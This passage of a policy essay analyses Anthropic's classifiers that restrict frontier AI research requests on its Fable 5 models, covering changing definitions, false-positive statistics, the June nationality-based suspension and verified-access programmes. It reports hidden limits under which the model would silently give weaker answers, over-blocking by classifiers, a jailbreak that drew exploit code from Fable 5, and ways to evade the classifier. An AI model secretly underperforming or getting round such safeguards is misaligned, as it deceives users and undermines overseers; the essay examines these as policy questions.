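Mowshowitz thought the change was worthwhile even if it meant many more flags. Hidden limits on 0.03 percent of requests might make the senders of 3 percent of requests suspicious, along with 10 or even 50 percent of organisations. He considered that much worse than visibly moving 0.3 percent of requests to a model that is still very good. The percentages are guesses, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact values. With a visible limit, people who aren't flagged know it and can stop worrying.

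*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 because of the export-control directive and that the model returned around July 1. Customers therefore had little time to try the new version, and most of the public argument about the restriction dates from a few days in June, when the limits were either hidden or had just become visible.

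### How the wording changed

Anthropic has since described the category in several other places. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, gives examples, as does *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5. *Refusals and fallback*, written for software developers, defines the category in one sentence. The table compares these wordings. An "ML accelerator" is a chip built for machine learning.

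| Version | Restricted activity | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| System card, June 9 | Requests "targeting frontier LLM development" | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, ML accelerator design |
| System card, June 11 | "Frontier LLM development", which the classifiers "narrowly target" | The same three |
| Fable help page, October | "A narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" | Distributed training infrastructure, ML accelerator design, kernels for "certain non-standard chips" |
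| Opus help page, November | "A small set of capabilities related to the development of frontier LLMs" | Kernels for "certain ML accelerators" |
| Developer documentation, November | Requests that "could help with the development of competing AI models" | None |

None of these passages defines "frontier". The revised system card also uses a second name for the category when it describes classifiers for "accelerating frontier AI development", which could include models that aren't language models.

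The October page does not include pretraining pipelines among its examples. The words "such as" show that the list is incomplete, so Anthropic may have stopped restricting these pipelines or may only have chosen other examples. A customer who builds them can't tell which. This uncertainty matters most to researchers who work on safety-focused pretraining, some of whom had worried about the June wording.

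The table below applies the wordings to six of the eight earlier test cases. It omits the hospital model and the payroll software, which match none of the wordings.

| Case | June examples | October examples | Developer documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library bug | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Serving kernel | No | Only if the chip is "non-standard" | Unclear |
| Student model | Yes | No | No |
| Web dataset | Probably | No | Possibly |
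| Phone chip | Probably | Probably | No |
| Agent environments | No | No | Yes |

The word "frontier" should exclude the student, and probably the phone maker, even where their work matches an example. But a classifier given a few hundred lines of training code may be unable to infer how large the finished model will be. The agent environments had the strongest safety case for restriction, but no published example mentions them or any other part of reinforcement learning. They fall in the category only under the developer documentation, which refers to competition and Anthropic's commercial terms.

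Anthropic's wording has shifted between safety and commercial reasons. In June it based the category mainly on a concern about helping other developers build powerful systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", and cited its terms of service as additional support. The developer documentation cites only the commercial terms. A government laboratory that builds a dangerous model and never sells it fits the June wording much better than the November wording.

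The inclusion of kernels suggests that the restriction was also meant to keep Claude from helping countries that can't buy the best chips. A kernel largely determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed a developer can use, so good kernels are especially valuable to those countries. An Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* that the US and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. The restriction was meant to keep Claude from eroding that lead, for example by "optimizing chips" developed by adversaries, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

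That national-security reason applies to different people than either of the other reasons. It would cover a Chinese engineer speeding up a harmless translation model on a Chinese chip, but not a reckless American developer using standard hardware. "Non-standard" also describes an adversary's chips poorly, because it could equally describe a new chip from an American start-up. Anthropic's help pages don't name the chips, so a kernel engineer has to send a request to find out.

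### Later models and other providers

By November the restriction had spread beyond the Fable models to Opus 5.5, which has similar classifiers and passes flagged requests to Opus 5. Opus 5 has no classifiers for this category, so a customer whose request is flagged on Fable 5.1 can send it to Opus 5 instead and loses only the difference in ability between the two models. This limits both the harm from a false positive and the protection the restriction can give.

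Fable 5.2, released on November 9, probably also restricts frontier LLM development, but this is less clear because Anthropic doesn't seem to have published separate wording for it. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), describes Fable as having strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the two models differ primarily in those fields. However, the summary of Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 also mentions only biology and cybersecurity among the added safeguards, even though the help page confirms that Fable 5.1 restricts frontier LLM development.

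No other large provider appears to have announced a classifier for frontier AI research. Anthropic told *Fortune* that forbidding customers to build competing AI systems is standard across the industry, and the contract clauses from OpenAI, Google and others broadly support this. But Anthropic's classifier, unlike a contract, acts on each request as it arrives, including requests from people who have broken no rule.

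Other companies may limit such work without announcing it. Mowshowitz argues that every AI company already weakens some answers in ways users can't see, because training a model to avoid sexual or violent material also changes how it handles related subjects. The comparison is fair in that users wouldn't know about either kind of limit, but the effects of training are part of the model for everyone, while the June limits would have applied only to requests a classifier flagged.

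### What the 0.03 percent figure measures

The share of traffic that a classifier flags includes both correct and mistaken flags. It would be the same whether all the flagged requests came from developers of frontier models or all came from students. It also leaves out the restricted requests that the classifier missed, so it doesn't measure classification error. It doesn't measure definition error either, because it doesn't show how many of the flagged requests would have helped anyone build a dangerous model.

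The figure also makes the effect seem smaller than it might be for the customers concerned. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect about 30 percent of their requests:

0.03 ÷ 0.1 = 0.3

Companies that develop AI probably use Claude more than most customers, which would lower the percentage. Anthropic hasn't published the data needed for a better estimate. Ready mistook the figure for a share of developers, which hides this concentration of use.

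Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 percent was for the hidden limits, which it described as narrower than visible ones could be. The revised system card omits the estimate, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a new one. According to Mowshowitz, many people on social media insisted that the true share must have been much higher. However, customers couldn't measure it themselves because the limits were hidden.

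Counting flagged requests also misses some of the disruption. After a fallback in Claude's apps, the rest of the conversation stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back, and switching back may lead to another flag because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user who asks for a summary of a folder could be moved from Fable to Opus for the rest of the conversation because one document describes distributed training.

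### Anthropic's statement on false positives

Anthropic's best evidence for the classifier is a statement on its help pages that, as of September 2026, this category, biology and distillation had the lowest false positive rates of its categories. Anthropic gives no numbers there, and the lowest rates could still be high. In its developer documentation, it makes a different claim about the same categories, that it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them.

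Both claims can be true even if many of the classifier's flags are wrong. In an invented example, customers send 10 million requests. The AI research classifier flags 3,000, of which 1,500 are false positives, and the cybersecurity classifier flags 300,000, of which 30,000 are false positives. The AI research classifier has the lower volume. It also has the lower false positive rate if Anthropic uses the usual definition, which divides false positives by all the requests outside the category. But half of its flags are wrong, compared with a tenth of the cybersecurity classifier's. A classifier for a rare activity will nearly always look good on volume and false positive rate.

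In the September system card, Anthropic describes false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". If Anthropic intends the classifier to block all work on distributed training, flagging a volunteer who repairs a distributed training library would not count as a false positive, however harmless the repair. The statement about September therefore covers only classification errors. Anthropic acknowledges in its developer documentation that "benign machine learning work" can trigger the category, but does not distinguish work that falls inside the category from work that the classifier misread.

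*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic cut the model's blocks in biology by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while still restricting fields such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic still considered the model safe after removing that many blocks, most of them were probably unnecessary. A month later, biology was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Anthropic has published no similar figure for frontier LLM development, so it is unclear whether that classifier made fewer mistakes to begin with or went through a similar correction.

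Anthropic's billing policy gives the statement some weight. In the three categories where it considers its classifiers most accurate, Anthropic charges for requests that it refuses before giving any answer, to make large-scale testing of the classifiers more expensive. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, as given by Interconnects, a refused request with 100,000 tokens of code attached would cost about a dollar. Customers who pay for mistakes have more reason to complain, so Anthropic presumably had some confidence in the classifier before it began charging.

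Users' reports don't settle the matter, because the best-known mistakes involved other classifiers. Understanding AI was moved to the older model in June for asking "What is protein?", evidently by the biology classifier. Mowshowitz couldn't get Fable 5 to discuss its own system card, but the card covers biology and cyberattacks as well as AI research. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" in a post quoted by Goldman, but he didn't single out a category. The user who lost access while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper gave one of the few accounts that seem to concern this restriction.

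There may be few reports because the classifier makes few mistakes, because researchers accept the Opus answer, or because their complaints go unnoticed among the far more numerous ones about biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders could now investigate, since each refusal sent to a developer's software carries a label, in this case "frontier_llm". A university group could submit several hundred requests that specialists had already sorted and count the labels. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and it would be somewhat more expensive because Anthropic charges for refusals, a measure it introduced against attackers.

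### The objections and Anthropic's reasons

The secrecy of the limits drew the widest criticism. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". Academic researchers worried that, when testing Fable 5's machine learning abilities, they would have mistaken the weakened answers for the model's true performance. Mowshowitz noticed that the system card lists undermining research at other large AI developers as one way a misaligned model could cause harm, and that the hidden limits would have had Claude do something similar on Anthropic's instructions.

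Anthropic's reply that hidden limits affect fewer people is correct as an engineering point but doesn't address the complaint about trust, which the reversal mostly did. On the day of the release, Lambert asked why there wasn't "a classifier to downgrade AI research requests", and Anthropic introduced one a day later. Lambert gave the company credit for the quick change but said it did not fully repair the trust. According to Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, another early critic, also thought Anthropic had done the right thing once it understood the reaction.

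Anthropic made the limits visible, but it still decides what they cover. Ready complained that Anthropic gives examples without drawing a clear line, while the techniques keep spreading to ordinary companies. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was a frontier research project about five years ago, and Ready now fine-tunes it for the travel app. A company that sells AI models has an obvious interest in defining the restricted category broadly. The developer documentation supports the suspicion that Anthropic has done this, because it defines the category by competition with Anthropic.

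Mowshowitz answers that a company may reasonably refuse to help competitors copy its best product, whether its motive is safety, profit or both. Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 to the public without the safeguards, so the realistic alternative for a flagged customer was an Opus model. This is a good defence of Anthropic's right to restrict the work, but it is less help to customers who want to know whether their own work is restricted. A commercial motive also makes it harder to trust the company's judgement in doubtful cases.

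Anthropic's own assessment of the model also complicates the safety reason. In the June system card, Anthropic found that the underlying model did not seem close to replacing its research staff and had not doubled the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz saw a tension between this and the claim that the model was too helpful to give to rivals. The two positions are compatible, because a model that can't replace researchers may still save them a lot of time, and a developer that is behind may gain more from it than Anthropic does. But the assessment does mean that Anthropic applied a lower threshold to its customers' research than to its own.

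The objection about power starts from the same asymmetry. Jeremy Howard proposed reversing the restriction, so that the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research while everyone else could. Howard wrote that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", but a rival could use the best model to overtake its maker, which would advance the frontier. The proposal would spread power more evenly, but it would also help developers with weaker safeguards, the harm Anthropic says it wants to prevent. Laboratories would also have a strong reason not to release their best models, since releasing one would help only their competitors.

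In a more modest version of the argument, Lambert says the restriction may affect only a tiny share of users, but that these include people outside the large companies who study how models work and spread that knowledge. Lambert considers them crucial to keeping the technology safe. Access to Opus 5 makes up for only part of what they lose. They also cannot apply for more access, since Anthropic's help pages still describe no verified access for AI research.

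Much of Anthropic's case depends on the restriction's effect on foreign developers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but developers there have routinely found ways around the ban. Terms of service and account closures are almost useless against such users, as Mowshowitz notes, but a classifier examines a request regardless of who sends it. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who expected that Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible now" to speed up their own work with Fable 5. Chan said this in the week of the release, before anyone could have tested the visible version for long. A determined laboratory can study the notices, split a project into harmless-looking pieces or use Opus 5, and no one, including Anthropic, appears to have published evidence that the restriction has slowed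 such a laboratory down.

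## What a provider can observe about task, purpose and user

A provider can enforce a category only if it can tell which requests fall in it. Reviewers who apply the rules on pathogens and spyware have the same problem, but they have more material and more time to review it.

An AI provider sees every request without anyone having to apply, but its customers don't have to explain what a request is for. A university's biosafety committee, by contrast, receives a written proposal from a scientist it may already know, and can ask questions before the experiment starts. An export licensing office receives an application that names a product, a buyer and a destination. Both rely on people to come forward, so they may never hear of a case if a researcher wrongly decides that a project needs no review or a company misreads the control list.

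| Reviewer | What it sees | When it acts | How fast its rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | A project's agent, methods and aim | Before the experiment, after weeks or months | Over years (the fifteen agents of 2012 stayed until 2024) |
| Export licensing office | A product, its buyer and the stated use | Before the sale, or later by withdrawing a licence | Over years (the US issued its rule on the 2013 controls in 2021) |
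| AI provider | The text of each request and any attached files | Within seconds | Within weeks (Anthropic retrained a cybersecurity classifier in June 2026 in under three) |

A provider's mistakes also tend to be less serious. A biology project that falls into the forbidden category loses its federal funding, while a flagged request to Claude usually gets an answer from a somewhat less capable model. A provider can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a committee could, and adjust its rule when customers complain.

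A single request rarely covers a whole project. An engineer who is building a language model might send thousands of requests over several months, most of them about crashes, file formats and slow code. Customers can also divide work among requests, accounts or other companies' models, so that no provider sees all of it.

### The evidence for each test

Of the six possible definitions of frontier AI research, a list of tasks is the easiest to apply to a single request. A customer who wants a faster kernel has to supply the code or describe the chip, and code for an unusual chip normally contains instructions that only that chip uses. Checking for these details takes away little extra privacy, since the model already has to read the request to answer it. The check becomes less reliable as the pieces of code get smaller, because twenty lines that pass numbers between processors could be part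 of a program for training a model or for forecasting the weather.

Scale sometimes shows up in a file. Training programs often read their settings from a configuration file, which may give the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The rule of thumb for pretraining then yields an estimate. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

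This is about six times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. But a customer can leave the file out, and a student may paste in the settings of a published model to ask what they mean. A company that rents out the computers has better evidence. Scher points out that cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, and similar tools might recognise AI research from a chip's power use and memory traffic. A company that sells both models and computing could compare the two kinds of evidence, but one firm would then be reading its customers' questions and monitoring their machines.

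Purpose leaves the least evidence. The provider has the customer's own account, plus hints such as a folder name or an earlier question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company and a poisoner might ask much the same things about that work. A purpose test catches people who state a bad purpose, and Anthropic's cybersecurity programme bans any request with "stated malicious intent". To check everyone else, the provider would have to read their plans and past conversations, which is the most intrusive kind of check, and it would often still have to guess.

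A user's identity is easier to establish, because governments and company registries keep records. A provider can ask for a passport, a live photograph or a registration number. Asking everybody would burden many people who would never send a restricted request, so it makes sense to ask only those who want an exemption. Although these documents are good evidence of identity, they are weak evidence of what somebody will do and don't show whom a contractor works for. Anthropic adds "a range of account trust signals" when it refines the safeguards on its Opus models. It doesn't say what the signals are, so customers can't tell whether their accounts look trustworthy.

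To judge a project rather than a single request, the provider has to keep old requests and compare them. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data with Fable 5, mainly to study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this had "real costs" with customers. With longer retention, the provider would see more of each project but would also hold more of its customers' unpublished work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a compromise the company is preparing, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated checks will run on requests and answers that stay in the customer's own storage.

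### Definitions that are easy or hard to check

Scher's June 2026 paper on verification is about how governments that have agreed to halt frontier AI research could catch cheating. Its methods show which kinds of violation leave evidence.

A ban on all new training would be among the easiest restrictions to check. Inspectors with access to the world's large computing clusters would only have to tell whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one. A ban on new training methods would be harder to check, though inspectors could review the code for each large run and confirm that every relevant method in it was already known. For limits on chip design, inspectors could focus on the handful of companies that manufacture the most advanced chips or sell the software for designing them.

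Improvements to training data are much harder to police. Scher thinks they may be hard even to define in an agreement, and suggests limiting how much AI-generated data developers use, which models may generate it, or which subjects it covers. Capping a model's abilities is also difficult, because nobody can currently establish the most a model can do. Scher also calls it "inherently difficult" to predict the later effects of research, which counts against the expected-effect definition.

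The rules that are easiest to check match the harm poorly. A ban on all training would stop the student and the hospital in the earlier test cases. A limit on AI-generated data would be fairly easy to state, but it would restrict many harmless datasets and miss an excellent one written by hand. Scher concedes that most realistic definitions would be harder to enforce by monitoring chip activity than a simple distinction between training and running models.

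Scher thinks companies that already run classifiers on their customers' requests would have only "a small difficulty" in adding AI research to the prohibited uses, but a large one in proving to outside inspectors that the checks covered everything. Anthropic's experience fits the first judgement, since it had a visible classifier in place within days of the criticism in June. But making a classifier accurate is harder than adding it, and Scher doesn't estimate how many mistakes it would make.

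### Nationality as a test

Nationality looks like an ideal basis for a category because the law defines it, passports record it, and it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. The Commerce Department allowed 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

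An email address, a payment card or an internet connection may suggest where a customer lives, but none of them establishes citizenship. The order restricted access by citizenship, so it covered a French engineer in Ohio but not an American in Paris. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The company could be sure of excluding every foreign national only by excluding every American as well, an extreme classification error that did not result from the category's wording.

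Ninety minutes is unusually short notice, and a company given several months could check users' passports. HSF Kramer observed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. But Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and checking them all would require a great deal of personal information, mostly from people who pose no danger.

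Nationality was also a poor proxy for the government's apparent concern. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An American could use the same method. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The suspension also disrupted ordinary businesses. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over it.

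On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what else Anthropic had changed, particularly to prevent access by foreign nationals. People outside the US could use Fable 5 again, so for that model at least, a tighter restriction on use had evidently replaced the restriction on who could use it.

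### What the biology revision changed

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Its staff then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier accordingly. The August 7 update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests.

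Most of that reduction came from what Anthropic calls the safety margin, which consists of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks to allow for classification errors. After the update, people could ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, the core of the category, still went to a less capable model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

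The 85 percent figure doesn't show how many restricted requests now get through. Suppose 1,000 requests a day fell back before the update, 100 of them harmful or dual-use, and 150 fall back after it. If those 150 include all 100 harmful or dual-use requests, the share of flags that are correct rises from 10 to 67 percent with no loss of protection. If they include only 60, the share still rises to 40 percent, but 40 restricted requests a day now reach the stronger model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally" still respond to harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a rate.

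Even so, the revision is a good sign for a category such as frontier AI research, because detailed descriptions of harmless work had removed most of the interruptions within two months of the release. Some harmless AI work would be just as easy to describe, such as explaining a published method, marking a student's exercise or fine-tuning a finished model for one task.

Biology was probably the easier case, though, because many harmless questions there, such as one about a cholesterol result, are on a different subject from dangerous ones, such as virology. A volunteer who repairs a distributed training library is working on the same subject as a frontier lab, and often on the same code. They differ in the scale of the project and the people behind it. Those facts are missing from the text, so better rules won't help a classifier tell the two apart.

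### Verified access for security and biology

With verified access, the provider learns some of those facts by asking the customer. In 2025 Anthropic vetted exempt users by hand, assessing whether an organisation was legitimate, how well it followed the company's policies and how it protected information. The process has since become more formal. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access for security professionals in October. The table is based on the programme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

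| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

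Applicants must provide more proof to get access for more dangerous work. An independent researcher can apply for the first tier with a photo ID and a description of the work. A penetration-testing firm that wants the second tier needs a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw, or something similar. A smaller firm can instead show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent redacted report or client reference. A company's in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the third tier together with the US government.

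The provider can't observe an applicant's purpose, so it checks documents and other people's permission instead, though these don't prove what the applicant intends. The classifiers also keep running after approval. Every tier still prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data, and a security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs a separate approval for each service.

The biology programmes put more weight on institutions. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also requires an organisation, with a research purpose that fits its mission. An independent biologist is therefore worse placed than an independent security researcher, who can at least apply for Anthropic's first tier. OpenAI's biology customers may use their access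 only for the work described in their approved application. OpenAI asks them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats, and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the most advanced biology, has a separate route.

OpenAI also has a programme for security work, called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions complaints by some security researchers that they don't understand what kind of access AI companies have given them.

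Anthropic requires everyone in its cybersecurity programme to accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption, and keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. OpenAI's biology terms set no separate retention period, but they let the company ask for more documents at any time. Both companies give approved customers more freedom to ask questions in exchange for some privacy, which is sensible when the provider can't judge their requests from the text alone.

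Appeals are the weakest part of these programmes. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for people who are excluded. Anthropic answers the question about criteria well for security work, since it lists the acceptable evidence in detail. For recourse, a rejected applicant to its cybersecurity programme can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI reserves a similar right. Neither company describes an independent reviewer.

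### Whether AI researchers could have a similar programme

Anthropic has no such programme for AI research, and copying the one for cybersecurity would not be straightforward. Security testers have certificates, accreditations and public records of the flaws they have found. The closest equivalents for AI researchers are university posts and publications, which many capable engineers lack. AI research also has no equivalent of the system owner who authorises a security test. The safety concern is what happens to a new model months later, including who holds its weights and whether it has safeguards. An applicant can promise to handle these well, but the provider can't check that promise when it grants access.

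The greater difficulty is that some applicants would be the provider's competitors. A security firm loses little by describing its tests to Anthropic, but a developer that describes an unpublished training method discloses it to a rival, which under the usual retention terms would also keep the requests. The provider also has a conflict of interest, because even a refusal that is justified on safety grounds will look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

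Anthropic's biology programme suggests that a provider can offer restricted access even when some applicants may be its competitors. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's biology work had moved beyond computer evaluations, so some of the drug companies that apply for access may compete with it. But drugs are a sideline for Anthropic, while AI models are its main product. Its developer documentation also defines the AI research category by competition, so a rival that applied would be asking for an exemption to do exactly what the rule forbids. A programme could admit such applicants only if Anthropic defined the category by safety.

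Technical measures could reduce how much applicants have to reveal. One is monitoring that leaves the data in the customer's own storage. Scher describes another for inspections of AI companies, in which an AI system could read a developer's code and tell inspectors only whether it breaks the rules, so that they never see the code. The inspectors would still have to be sure that the system reads all the code and that nobody has tricked it, and Scher treats both as unsolved problems. A frontier lab would probably decline such an arrangement anyway, since it can use its own models.

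A programme for people who don't compete with the provider looks much more practical. Students and independent researchers could show an ID, describe their project, state the largest training run they plan, and get a decision in a few days. Universities and nonprofits with bigger projects could register their plans in advance. Scher recommends registration because it prevents accidental violations and gives deliberate violators fewer excuses. Ethics boards and drug regulators already review research plans, and Scher expects automated review could be much faster.

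Such declarations would also give the provider evidence it lacks today. It can't normally see the scale of a customer's project, but it could compare a declared limit with the configuration files it sees later. OpenAI already treats false information in a biology application as a material breach of contract. The comparison would work less well against someone who keeps those files from the provider. An approved researcher could also still pass useful results to a reckless developer or go to work for one.

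Anthropic's separate approval for work on behalf of clients would be particularly useful here. The contractor who builds simulated offices for training AI agents may look harmless until the provider learns who is buying them. If the contractor had to register each client, the provider would know this before the work began. But it would also learn which of its rivals were buying, so someone outside the company would need to decide whether to approve the work, or at least hear any appeal.
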